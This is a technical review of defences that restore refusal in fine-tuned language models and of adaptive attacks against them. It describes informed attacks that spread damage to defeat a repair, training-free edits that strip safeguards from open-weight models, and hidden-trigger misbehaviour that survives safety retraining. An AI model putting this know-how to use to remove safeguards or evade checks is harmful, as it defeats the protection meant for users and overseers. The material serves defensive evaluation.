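An adaptive attacker may know only a repair's method, or also the checkpoints and settings it uses. Safe LoRA, for example, keeps the parts of a fine-tuning update that lie in the directions in which alignment changed the weights. An attacker who knows the method knows that these directions matter, and can compute them from the model's checkpoints before and after alignment, which developers of open-weight models often publish. An attacker who also knows the settings, such as the threshold for projecting a layer, can run the whole repair privately and check in advance whether an attack would get past it.

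An attacker who acts before the repair tries to do damage that the repair will miss. An attacker who acts after it has the repaired model, and can train it again or remove the repair. *Gradient Immunity* (2026), which tests a defence against malicious fine-tuning, leaves repairs out of its comparison because an attacker with full control of the training could trivially get round them. This is clearly right, since such an attacker can just skip the repair, but it doesn't apply when the attacker has to hand the model over and let the defender make the last change. Most of the evidence on adaptive attacks against repairs concerns that situation.

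Athalye and colleagues also recommend scoring each test item by the attack that works best on it. Suppose two attacks each get a model to answer 40 of 100 harmful requests, with no overlap. Each attack has a success rate of 40%, but an attacker who makes one copy of the model with each attack can get answers to 80 requests.

### Lessons from image classifiers

Researchers learned to test this way on image classifiers, which attackers can fool with image changes that a person would hardly notice. Hardly any papers on defences at leading machine learning conferences included an adaptive attack in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020. Even so, when Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) retested thirteen defences from such papers in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, they got past all of them. Twelve of the thirteen teams replied when told of the results, and all agreed that the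 new attacks worked.

The original tests had failed mostly because the attacks were poorly targeted. One defence used a separate detector for each kind of object, and its developers had tested it with an attack designed for it. That attack tried to fool all the detectors, although only one affected the outcome. Aiming the attack at that one detector lowered the system's accuracy under attack from 30% to 11%. Tramèr and colleagues then doubled the number of steps and restarted the attack ten times from random points, which lowered accuracy by only about one more percentage point.

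They concluded that tests against earlier attacks are only a "useful sanity check", because someone can always build a weak defence that stops a particular attack. A leading automated attack tool had tested four of the same defences, and it only partly broke two that they had broken completely. A fixed set of fine-tuning attacks, such as the nine in *TamperBench*, probably has the same limitation when used to test a repair.

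The comparison with image classifiers isn't exact. Attackers of image classifiers could make only tiny changes to an image, while someone who fine-tunes a model can change billions of weights. But an image classifier's defence is in place before the attack, whereas a developer who repairs a model after fine-tuning can inspect the damage first. This is an advantage if the repair makes good use of what the developer finds.

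### Locating refusal and freezing it

Lee and colleagues applied the adaptive standard to refusal. In their experiments, the attacker fine-tunes one of six aligned models on 5 to 100 harmful examples. The defender has the model from before and after fine-tuning but never sees the training data.

Harmful and harmless prompts stayed separable in the damaged models. Given one of each at random, a simple classifier trained on the original model's activations scored the harmful one higher between 75% and 99.5% of the time, depending on the model, layer and run. But the attack had shifted all the scores, so the classifier's original cut-off was in the wrong place. With that cut-off, it sorted at most 60% of the prompts correctly in 49 of 72 tests, when guessing would get 50%. A repair that uses a fixed cut-off to decide which requests to refuse could therefore fail even though the model still separates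 the two groups. Resetting the cut-off raised the average accuracy across the two groups from 60% to 71% on new prompts in Llama-3.1-8B.

Copying the original model's activations into the damaged Llama-3.1-8B restored refusal only when done at about layer 15 of 32 or later. Activations from a harmless prompt produced refusals at most 10% of the time, so the effect depended on the content of the activations.

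If the model can still refuse when its activations are intact at the middle layers, a company could defend it by freezing every layer up to that depth during fine-tuning. An earlier method called SPPFT freezes a band of middle layers for much the same reason, but its developers had tested it on ordinary instructions and on data with hidden triggers, not against an attacker who knew which layers were frozen. Lee and colleagues froze the first 18 layers of Llama-3.1-8B and let an informed attacker train the remaining layers on 100 harmful examples. The model then refused at most 1% of harmful requests, compared with 92% to 96% originally. None of the other five models refused more than 4%.

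The damage had moved to the layers that weren't frozen. In the frozen Llama model, copied activations now restored refusal only from layer 27 or 28. In the other models, this depth was two to nine layers above the frozen part. The original measurement had correctly located the damage from an ordinary attack, but the attack didn't depend on damaging those particular layers.

Freezing worked much better against small amounts of harmful data. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B refused harmful requests after each attack, as a range over three runs. The last column is a control, in which the researchers froze the same number of layers at the other end of the model.

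| Training data | Nothing frozen | First 18 layers frozen | Last 18 layers frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 harmful examples | 0–5% | 91–96% | 16–24% |
| 100 harmful examples | 0% | 0–1% | 0% |
| 100 examples, 5% harmful | 0–10% | 74–92% | 2–6% |
| 100 examples, 15% harmful | 0–2% | 8–14% | 0–2% |
| 100 examples, 35% harmful | 0–2% | 0–4% | 0–2% |

The model with its first 18 layers frozen learned the harmless task in the mixed data almost as well as the unrestricted model. So freezing could protect a customer whose data accidentally contains a few harmful examples, but it wouldn't stop an attacker, who can include more of them.

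How well freezing works also depends on the measure. Lee and colleagues checked every answer for a standard refusal phrase and also used Llama Guard, a safety classifier, to rate whether the answer was unsafe. The two measures gave different results for 9,653 of about 91,000 answers to harmful requests. Of these, 92% contained no refusal phrase but were rated safe by Llama Guard.

Among 1,800 answers from the six models, freezing raised the share of such answers from 7% to 30%. Two thirds of such answers included a legal or ethical warning. One model, asked to teach people how to bully others online, replied that it is best to be respectful and kind. With freezing, OLMo-2-13B refused at most 1% of requests in the usual words, but its share of unsafe answers fell from around 90% to between 23% and 63%. A researcher who counted only refusal phrases would conclude that freezing had done nothing.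 Counting only unsafe answers would hide the fact that the model had almost stopped refusing. Published attack success rates can obscure this difference because some count every answer that isn't a refusal and others count only harmful ones.

### Removing the largest directions of an update

Lee and colleagues also tested a repair, which removes the largest parts of the fine-tuning update. Any matrix can be written as a sum of simple pieces:

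ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece measures how much of the input lies along one direction, v, multiplies that amount by σ, and adds the result to the output along another direction, u. The pairs of directions are called singular directions, and the numbers σ, sorted from largest to smallest, are singular values. A small example is

| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
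| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The update's singular values are 7, 7, 1 and 1. It maps the input (1, 1, 1, 1) to (7, 7, 1, 1), and removing its top two directions changes that output to (0, 0, 1, 1). The squares of the singular values measure how much of the update each direction holds. They add up to 49 + 49 + 1 + 1 = 100, so the top two directions hold 98% of the update and removing them leaves 2%.

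The repair does this to every matrix that the fine-tuning changed. It needs the aligned model to work out the update, but it doesn't need an unaligned model or harmful examples. In four of the models, attacked with 5 to 100 harmful examples, removing the top two directions brought refusal back to 76% to 100% wherever the attack had worked. Removing two random directions never brought it above 26%. Lee and colleagues point out that this comparison is less informative because random directions also hold less of the update.

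The repair also looked good on other measures. Over twelve runs on three of the models, it raised average refusal on one set of harmful requests from 1% to 94%, close to the original 95.5%. Refusal on two other sets recovered to about 82%, compared with 88% and 94% originally. The repaired models refused fewer than 1% of harmless requests. Without the study's later tests, this would have been one of the strongest results for any repair.

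But all these attacks used the same short training and changed only part of each layer. Lee and colleagues varied both on Llama-3.1-8B. They measured recovery as refusal after the repair divided by the original model's refusal, so 1 means complete recovery.

| Attack on Llama-3.1-8B | Refusal after repair, relative to original |
|---|---|
| Original attack | 0.99 |
| Adapter covering more of each layer | 0.74 |
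| The wider adapter, trained for longer | 0.35 |
| Attacker who knew the repair | 0.00 |

The wider adapter and the longer training are ordinary choices for a customer. With them, most of the repair's effect disappeared even though no one was trying to defeat it, so the first results depended heavily on one way of fine-tuning.

The informed attacker spread the damage across many directions, so that no two held much of it. In the small example, this is like replacing 7, 7, 1 and 1 with 5, 5, 5 and 5. The squares still add up to 100, but removing two directions now leaves half the update in place. In the real model, the top two directions held about 60% of an ordinary attack's update but only 15% of the spread one. After the repair, the model refused nothing, and Llama Guard rated 94% to 98% of its answers unsafe, about the same share as before the repair.

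A second attacker used the same knowledge in a different way and did much worse. In one of three runs, the attack didn't remove refusal. In the other two, the repair brought refusal back to between 72% and 94%. Knowing the repair therefore doesn't guarantee a successful attack, and if Lee and colleagues had tried only this attacker, they might have concluded that the repair was fairly robust.

They tested the informed attackers only on Llama-3.1-8B. The other three models had recovered even more fully at first, but that is little evidence of how they would do against a spread attack. The attack exploits how the repair works, not a weakness of one model.

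Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B nine times on 100 examples, of which 5%, 15% or 35% were harmful. Removing four directions instead of two restored refusal to between 98% and 100% every time, without making the model refuse more harmless requests. The minimum number of directions needed varied from one to four, and none of their measurements of the update predicted it.

How much of the harmless task the repaired models kept depends on the measure. With the smallest sufficient number of directions removed, they kept 98% of the improvement in the probability they gave the reference answers, but only 28% of the improvement in how closely their own answers matched the reference wording. The second figure could matter a lot to a company that wants its model to write in a particular way. Removing four directions would probably not stop the spread attack, because those directions would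 contain only about 30% of an evenly spread update.

### Shrinking the update and looking for warning signs

Lee and colleagues also tested a Safe LoRA-style projection and included a control that few papers use. Projection changes an update's direction but also makes it smaller, and a smaller harmful update does less harm. The control shrinks the original update to the same length as the projected one without changing its direction. For example, if the update (3, 4) is projected to (3, 0), the control is (1.8, 2.4), which also has length 3.

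They compared the two on Llama-3.1-8B, with the threshold set so that every layer was projected:

| Attack | Refusal after projection | Refusal after matched shrinking |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, wider adapter | 88–96% | 48–78% |
| Ordinary, original adapter | 80–94% | 28–70% |
| Informed, spread damage | 94–98% | 94–98% |
| Informed, second strategy | 92–94% | 92–94% |

Projection clearly worked better than simply shrinking the update against ordinary attacks, but no better against the informed attackers, so its success against them is no evidence that the directions of alignment are special. The shrunken update was also only 8% of the spread attack's original size. Removing that much takes the model most of the way back to its aligned state, and would probably remove most of a customer's task training too.

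Both informed attackers had prepared for the removal of two directions, not for projection, so the high refusal rates in the last two rows don't show that projection withstands an attacker who knows about it. The result also depended on the threshold. At 0.5, where the method leaves more layers unchanged, the model refused only 2% to 6% of harmful requests after the spread attack.

A repair that sometimes fails would still be useful if the developer could tell when. The spread attack leaves an obvious trace, because its singular values are unusually even. Lee and colleagues measured this with the participation ratio:

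(Σ σᵢ²)² / Σ σᵢ⁴

which they divided by the number of directions available. For singular values of 7, 7, 1 and 1, it is 100² / 4,804, or about 2.1, and dividing by 4 gives 0.52. For 5, 5, 5 and 5 it is 100² / 2,500 = 4, which gives 1.

Lee and colleagues computed this score for 75 harmless fine-tunes of Llama-3.1-8B and set an alarm threshold that would flag no more than 5% of them. The highest harmless score was 0.554, while the spread attack scored 0.973. They then tried to make the attack less conspicuous, but its score never fell below 0.80, so in this test the attacker couldn't both defeat the repair and avoid the alarm.

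But most of the failures came from ordinary attacks. The repair failed on 14 attacked models, restoring less than 80% of the original refusal. Of these, the alarm caught only the three spread attacks. It missed ten ordinary fine-tunes and one by the second informed attacker, all of which scored well within the harmless range. A company that relied on this alarm would catch one kind of deliberate evasion but release most of the models that the repair had failed to fix.

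### A larger budget is a weaker test than a new strategy

Some papers call an attack adaptive when the attacker only gets more of the same resources. *Addition by Subtraction* (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, 2026) proposes ABS-Align, a defence that strengthens an aligned model before anyone attacks it. The method finds the neurons that refusal depends on most and gradually switches them off while training the model to refuse without them. It then switches them back on, so that refusal depends on more of the network.

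The main attack finds and deletes safety neurons in five rounds. The adaptive attacker gets up to fifteen. The table shows how harmful the worst answer to each request was across all rounds, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Undefended, 5 rounds | ABS-Align, 5 rounds | ABS-Align, 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.81 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.74 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
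| Qwen-3-4B | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.29 |

The defence held up well against tripling the budget, although harmfulness more than doubled in two of the models. It also helped against two attacks of other kinds. Erasing the refusal direction, for instance, gave a score of 0.80 on the undefended Gemma model and 0.08 on the defended one. But none of the attacks was designed to exploit how ABS-Align works. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko also exclude fine-tuning from the attacks they consider, so the results can't show whether a repair would last through further training.

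More rounds let an attacker search further with the same strategy. This adds very little if the defence has made that strategy unproductive, as the image classifier experiments showed. A new strategy can succeed with less effort. The spread attack on Llama-3.1-8B defeated the repair completely with a weight update less than half the size of a comparable ordinary attack's. A test that only increased the number of training steps would have produced larger updates and might never have found this attack.

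*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) separates the two kinds of test more clearly. It presents PATCHER, another defence that acts before fine-tuning, and tests longer attacks separately from attacks with different training settings or a different training objective. It includes the second group because users may choose many datasets and training methods. These attacks are a good test of ordinary variation, but an attacker who knows PATCHER might choose a different kind of attack.

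Chhabra and colleagues use "adaptive" in yet another sense, for automated attacks that try prompts on a model and improve them to make it comply. They test three such attacks against SPECTRA, which builds the aligned model's refusal direction into the fine-tuned weights. The success rate of one attack, TAP, fell from 58% to 0% on the legal version of Llama-2 but rose from 8% to 10% on the financial version of Gemma-2.

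These searches adapt to the repaired model's responses without using knowledge of how SPECTRA repaired it. They also don't change the weights, and all of them work on unrepaired models. A test aimed at SPECTRA would start before the repair, with fine-tuning meant to leave too little refusal signal for SPECTRA to strengthen. Chhabra and colleagues acknowledge that sufficiently adaptive attacks could probably get around their method.

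### Harmful behaviour under an untested condition

An attacker can also leave a repair nothing to find. Suppose that a fine-tuned model refuses harmful requests normally but complies when a particular condition is present in the prompt. A developer who doesn't know the condition sees a safe model before the repair and a safe model after it. If the condition appeared by chance in one of every 10,000 prompts, a test with 500 prompts would include it at least once only about 5% of the time:

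1 − (1 − 0.0001)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

Even then, one bad answer among 500 would look like noise.

This can happen without an attacker. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure computer code, a narrow kind of bad example that can teach a model to misbehave generally. They then tried to correct the models with up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation. The corrected models could pass the standard tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembled the original coding data.

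Mixing good examples in from the start had a similar effect. When 20% of GPT-4o's training data was insecure code, it gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary test questions. The rate rose to 22.3% when the prompt asked for the answer in a code-like format, and GPT-4.1 reached 31.2% in the same test. The questions measured broad misbehaviour, such as hostile or dangerous advice, rather than refusal. But retraining on refusals is a very similar correction, so it could plausibly leave the same gap.

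According to the survey by Li and colleagues, some hidden conditional behaviours almost disappear after one round of renewed safety training, while others survive several rounds. A developer who sees one disappear therefore can't assume that others have gone too.

The training data may reveal the condition. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) used AI agents to inspect fine-tuned models for signs of tampering. One model gave misaligned answers 6.33% of the time without its hidden condition and 40.33% with it. The agent's evidence included the model's 12,000 training examples, about half of which contained the condition. A developer who receives only the finished weights, like the defender in Lee and colleagues' experiments, can't search the training data for the condition.

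A repair can sometimes remove hidden behaviour without identifying what triggers it. *Selective Channel Restoration for Backdoored Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a repair for models that describe images and answer questions about them. Attackers had trained the models to give a chosen response whenever an image contained a hidden visual trigger. Using only clean examples, the repair finds the parts of the model that are most sensitive to small disturbances and resets them to their values from before fine-tuning.

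Before the repair, six kinds of trigger worked 91% to 99% of the time on image captioning in two models. After it, none worked more than 1.7% of the time, and captions for normal images stayed about as good. Ordinary training on clean data removed three of the six triggers almost completely and left the other three nearly unchanged. The repair's success is encouraging for repairs that undo changes to the weights, because they don't depend on having seen the harmful behaviour. However, the attackers in this study could change only the small component that connects the image system to the language model, so the defender knew where to look. Hidden behaviour in a fine-tuned language model could be in any of the weights that training changed.

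### Five checks for a defence

Lee and colleagues end with five checks for defences that protect a particular place or direction in a model. The checks apply equally well to most repairs, but they don't cover hidden conditions, because a tester can complete all five without using a prompt that contains the condition.

1. Tell the attacker how the defence works. For SPECTRA, this would mean testing it on models that someone had fine-tuned specifically to defeat it.
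2. Report the range in which the defence works. Freezing kept Llama-3.1-8B safe at ten harmful examples and had failed by twenty-five. A company could compare such a range with how much harmful data its filters usually miss.
3. Test harmless requests too. In one experiment, Lee and colleagues added the original refusal direction back to a damaged Qwen model's activations. It then refused 98% of harmful requests, almost as many as the original model, but also 66% of plainly harmless ones, none of which the original had refused.
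4. Compare the defence with a simpler change of the same size. For RESTA, which adds a safety vector to the weights, a tester could add a random vector of the same length, or shrink the fine-tuning update by an equal amount.
5. Give the defender something to measure that shows when the defence has failed. The measurement has to work on ordinary failures as well as deliberate attacks, and the alarm based on singular values missed ten of the ordinary ones.

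## Models whose weights are public

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, whoever downloads them decides what happens to any repair. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which runs on the company's own machines. Outside testers found that the update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored the earlier version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month, because existing copies would keep working even if OpenAI stopped distributing the model.

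### What the holder of the weights can do

Whoever holds public weights can make the last change to the model, unlike the informed attackers in Lee and colleagues' tests, who had to hand their model to a defender for the final change. A repair in the weights lasts only as long as its durability D(*c*, *k*) allows, and the holder chooses both the kind of training and the number of steps. A repair in an adapter, such as SLDR, relies on weights that the holder can retrain, and the adapter may no longer work with them after enough retraining. An outside classifier such as HyperSafe may work better after ordinary training, because fine-tuned models still separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

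Someone with the weights can also discard anything separate from them, including SLDR's adapter and HyperSafe's classifier, so repairs in the weights themselves have an advantage. Casper and colleagues call outside filters trivial to disable for anyone who has the model.

Some repairs in the weights are easy to reverse, though. RESTA adds a fixed quantity, γδ, so anyone who knows γ and δ can subtract it. Antidote sets weights to zero and Safe LoRA discards part of the update, and nobody can calculate the lost values from the repaired model alone. This protects the repair only if the unrepaired model has stayed private. If a developer publishes a fine-tuned model, notices the damage and then publishes a repaired version, both versions remain in circulation.

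Anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep trying to break the repair unobserved, wherever the repair is located. A fine-tuning service, by contrast, can see every job and turn away a customer who keeps submitting suspicious data. If the holder is hostile, the repair should therefore be judged by its worst case, D_worst. Warning signs like the one Lee and colleagues built from singular values don't help, because no defender inspects the fine-tuned model.

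The developer also can't make anyone install an update. For example, SLDR worked badly on requests in Zulu. A company that hosted the model could retrain the router to fix this, and every user would get the new router at once. If the weights were public, the company could only publish a new version, and people who preferred the old behaviour would keep the old file.

### Changes that need no training

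Researchers have mostly tested safeguards for open-weight models by fine-tuning the models. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) instead used two well-known attacks that need no training, one that edits the model's weights and one that leaves them unchanged. They tested TAR and a newer safeguard, SEAM, which trains a model so that any step towards harmful answers also makes it less competent in general. Attack success rose from below 10% to between 16% and 96%, depending on the safeguard, the model and the set of requests.

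The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct before and after the edit. The columns are three public sets of harmful requests.

| Safeguard | BeaverTails | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training only | 13% → 85% | 5% → 97% | 7% → 97% |
| SEAM | 2% → 73% | 0% → 96% | 1% → 93% |
| TAR | 5% → 26% | 4% → 62% | 29% → 33% |

SEAM gave almost no protection on two of the three sets. TAR looks much better, but its figures are inconsistent. It started at 29% on HarmBench, which doesn't match the "below 10%" summary, and its figure after the edit is 33% in this table but 77% in another table in the same paper. In a separate experiment with the same starting model and BeaverTails, the edit succeeded against TAR 83% of the time.

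Kuo and colleagues counted a request as answered if any of 96 variants of the edit worked on it. This scoring is fair for an attacker who can retry in private, but generous for an attack on a service that monitors its users. Ten variants chosen in advance achieved, on average, about 85% of the success rate of all 96. The edit also did little harm to the model's abilities. The model with only ordinary refusal training fell from 68% to 67% on the MMLU knowledge test.

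A second study, *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, also found large increases in harmful answers after changes that required no training. One of its three models, SafeLM-1.7B, had safety built in during pretraining, so the weakness isn't limited to safeguards that developers add after pretraining.

Kuo and colleagues attribute the failures to knowledge the model gained in pretraining. TAR and SEAM try to stop an attacker from training harmful behaviour into a model, but pretraining has already supplied most of what the attacker wants, and only refusal stops the model from producing it. Repairs restore refusal and generally leave that knowledge in place, so they probably have the same weakness. SPECTRA may be especially vulnerable because it strengthens the same refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues erased to make models comply.

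Developers can also train a model to resist the edit. Kuo and colleagues' defence, ART, does this by simulating the edit during training. On Llama-3.1-8B, ART lowered the edit's success rate from 99% to 65%, but fine-tuning succeeded about 77% of the time with or without ART. When ART was combined with TAR, the edit succeeded 67% of the time and fine-tuning 43%. In a small Gemma model, ART alone raised refusal of harmless requests from 0% to 11%.

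### Hostile holders, honest fine-tuners and platforms

Someone who wants to remove a repair will use the easiest method available, so a repair that lasts through 5,000 steps of harmful training offers little protection if a quick edit removes it. Many people don't even need to make that edit, because models with disabled safeguards are already available, and repairing another model doesn't remove them. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards.

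An honest fine-tuner is in a much better position. Suppose a hospital downloads an aligned model, trains it on discharge letters and finds that it now answers harmful requests. The hospital has no reason to delete an adapter or switch off a filter. It can apply the repair after this training and again after every later round. If the repair needs reference checkpoints, the hospital can download the aligned original and perhaps the pretrained version.

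The loss of refusal is harder to detect, because a team that tests only how well the model writes discharge letters won't notice it. A repair may also need adjusting to the way the team trained its model, since Lee and colleagues' repair lost most of its effect after longer training with a wider adapter. So the hospital should measure refusal before and after the repair, and check that the letters are still good.

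A platform that redistributes models receives both kinds of upload. According to Casper and colleagues, platforms such as Hugging Face can struggle to identify and remove models that break their content policies, partly because the models are so numerous and varied in design. Researchers have reconstructed family trees of models from the weights alone and built statistical tests of whether two models were trained independently. A platform could use such methods to find an upload's aligned parent, then compare how often the two refuse and offer a repaired copy next to the original, showing the refusal rate of each.

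Repairing a model's refusal would mainly help people who download the model for ordinary work and never wanted it to lose its refusal. It wouldn't stop someone who prefers the unrepaired version, which may be available elsewhere. A repair in the weights would suit a platform best, because users often copy a model file without the other components that come with it.

### Training a model to resist tampering

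A developer can also act before release, so that every downloaded copy carries the protection. TAR does this by rehearsing the attack. At each step it runs a short harmful fine-tune from the current weights, measures how strongly the damaged model prefers harmful answers to refusals, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would do less damage:

TAR loss(θ) = average over simulated attacks of [harmfulness loss of the model after attacking θ]

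A second term keeps the model's predictions and internal activations on harmless text close to what they were. The ordinary repairs described earlier have no equivalent of the first term, so they only make the model refuse now, while TAR also tries to make it refuse after the next change.

Kuo and colleagues found that the safeguard TAR lowered the success rate of harmful fine-tuning on Llama-3.1-8B from 76.6% to 50.4%. None of the four other safeguards they tested, including RepNoise, lowered it by more than 20 points. RepNoise had already failed in Qi and colleagues' retest after ordinary fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples.

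TAR also reduces general ability far more than most repairs do. It lowered the MMLU score from 68.0% to 47.4%, whereas SPECTRA's largest loss on any general test was five points. A hospital would probably rather have the more capable model and repair it when needed. A developer who worries mainly about hostile use could justify the loss more easily, but only if the protection works, and the low-compute edit casts doubt on that.

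Few developers publish the evidence needed to judge how long repairs to refusal last after fine-tuning. When Casper and colleagues reviewed the field, they knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release.

### Leaving harmful material out of the training data

Removing a model's refusal reveals much less if the model never learned the dangerous material. The models in O'Brien and colleagues' *Deep Ignorance* were pretrained on data filtered to exclude dangerous biology, and could therefore resist up to 10,000 steps of adversarial fine-tuning. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, but it also discarded many harmless documents.

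The main weakness of filtering training data is that a model can still use information it never learned. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered model could answer questions about biological threats when the prompt included a textbook or paper with the answer. Many models can search the web, so they may find such a document themselves. A company that runs the model can monitor what it looks up, but it can't do this for a downloaded copy.

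How well filtering works also depends on the subject and on how well the developer does it. Casper and colleagues cite a test on gpt-oss in which filtering was ineffective. They conclude that removing material on a whole field of science can produce durable protection, while filtering for toxicity, refusal or narrow scientific topics does not. Filtering and repair therefore protect against different harms. If the hospital's model was filtered and later loses its refusal, it will know little about biological weapons but may still write threats or insults. A repair can restore its refusal to write those.

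Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, tried something similar with hacking in October 2026. Before releasing its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro, it removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results on Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
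|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The removal reduced the number of tasks solved by only about a tenth, and the model still solved more than twice as many as its predecessor. But Moonshot said it aimed only to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models can do. Without the removal, the model would have beaten DeepSeek's, but the released version did not, so Moonshot met this aim.

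The result is probably a poor guide to what pretraining filters can do. K3.1 Pro builds on K3, and Maier (2026) says in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the two share a base and differ mainly in later training. Filtering the later training data can't remove what K3 had already learned. The scores are also for the model as Moonshot released it, before anyone trained it on the missing material. Hacking may be an especially hard case because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers, and Casper and colleagues list separating defensive from offensive knowledge as an open problem.

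### Decoy answers

Russinovich (2026), in *Fool's Gold*, assumes that attackers will succeed in removing refusal and tries to make what they get unreliable. The method trains the model to give decoys once its refusal is gone. A decoy is a fluent, confident answer to a hazardous request with a critical detail wrong. During training, the method simulates the removal of refusal and minimises

loss = (loss on decoys, refusal removed) + (loss on refusals, model intact) + 2 × (drift from the original on harmless requests, model intact)

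The first term trains the model on the decoys, and the other two keep the released model behaving normally. In a second stage, the model, with its refusal removed, gives several answers, a judge marks which are flawed, and further training makes the model more likely to give the flawed ones.

Russinovich tested whether behaviour can be tied to an attack in this way by teaching Qwen3-14B to produce a harmless marker phrase. When trained under the simulated attack, the model produced the phrase in 0.55% of answers before a real attack and 99.98% afterwards. With ordinary training, the figures were 78.31% before and 0.14% afterwards.

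He then tested decoys on eight models, using chemical and biological requests. The main measure is the share of answers with a fatal flaw, meaning an error that would make the procedure fail as written. Seven models passed, with fatal flaws in 51% to 90% of answers after an attack. The eighth, Qwen3.5-9B, had fatal flaws in only 20%, compared with 14% without the defence. The table shows four of the models that passed. Its last column gives the share of test requests for which an attacker could assemble a fully usable procedure from 64 answers.

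| Model | Fatal flaws, undefended | Fatal flaws, defended | Recovered from 64 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 18.6% | 89.9% | 8.3% |
| gemma-4-31B | 1.8% | 85.7% | 25.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 45.2% | 72.6% | no valid measurement |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 13.0% | 50.8% | 62.5% |

The defence makes single answers less trustworthy, but a patient attacker still recovered most procedures from Qwen3.5-27B. Each recovery figure is based on only 24 requests, so small differences between models mean little.

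Later training weakens the decoys too. After 3,000 steps on harmless data, fatal flaws in the attacked Qwen3-14B's answers fell from 83.4% to 42.4%, mostly because the answers became vaguer. The share of critical details it got right stayed at about 16%. An attacker with a second source of hazardous answers cut fatal flaws to 29.5% and raised the share of critical details the model got right to 38%, still below the 53% for a model that never had the defence.

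The method also fails completely if a clean copy of the model is public, since an attacker can use that copy instead, so it suits only a model's first release. But a public aligned copy helps with repair, because the honest fine-tuner can use it as a reference checkpoint.

Decoys also carry risks for innocent users. Someone who downloads a modified version without knowing its history could get false answers stated confidently. A wrong detail can also make a procedure more dangerous. An audit found a possible increase in hazard in 6.9% of the defended models' outputs, compared with 1.3% of naturally flawed outputs. Even with refusal intact, the defended gpt-oss-20b gave specific wrong values for harmless laboratory protocols about five percentage points more often. Decoys also don't make a model decline harmful requests again, which is what a hospital would want if its model had lost its refusal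 by accident.

### Who answers for a modified model in the EU

The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, broadly whoever develops the model and puts it on the EU market. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), if a developer uploads its model to a repository that another company hosts, the provider is the developer, not the host.

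Someone who fine-tunes a published model becomes a provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (roughly, its potential for large-scale harm). The European Commission's (2025) indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original's training compute, the cutoff is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others.

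Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. Computing power is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of training data, so for a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, a third would mean training on about 5 trillion more. A harmful fine-tune on 100 examples of 500 tokens each uses 50,000 tokens in one pass, which is 100 million times fewer. An edit that needs no training uses even less computing power.

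The test fits refusal badly because a change that takes very little compute can remove it. The Commission could still argue in a particular case that such a change significantly altered the model's systemic risk, since the one-third figure is only indicative. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes modifiers as becoming providers only in exceptional circumstances, specifically when they pass that figure. Those who pass it must document only their own changes and new training data.

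So the hospital won't normally become the model's provider by repairing its model or failing to. If it builds the model into an AI system, it may have separate duties as that system's provider. A hostile holder who keeps a modified model for private use probably isn't a provider either, because a provider must supply the model in the course of a commercial activity. Other laws may still apply to what that person does with it.

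Most of the responsibility therefore stays with the original developer. If its model poses systemic risk, the developer must assess and reduce that risk even when the weights are public and the licence is open. The Commission reasons that a developer can't reasonably foresee how modifications above the threshold will change the risk. By implication, it expects developers to consider smaller modifications, which include nearly every way of removing refusal described here. Safeguards can help a developer meet its duty to reduce risk, but the developer can't use them to argue that its model poses no systemic risk.

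It is less clear whether the company or the customer made the modification when a customer fine-tunes a model through the company's service. The Commission decides case by case, and control of the weights may be an important factor.

These rules were still in place in late 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that has applied since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's summary of the amendments, lists no change to the treatment of modifiers. The guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

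Enforcement has begun, however. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*). The EU's AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

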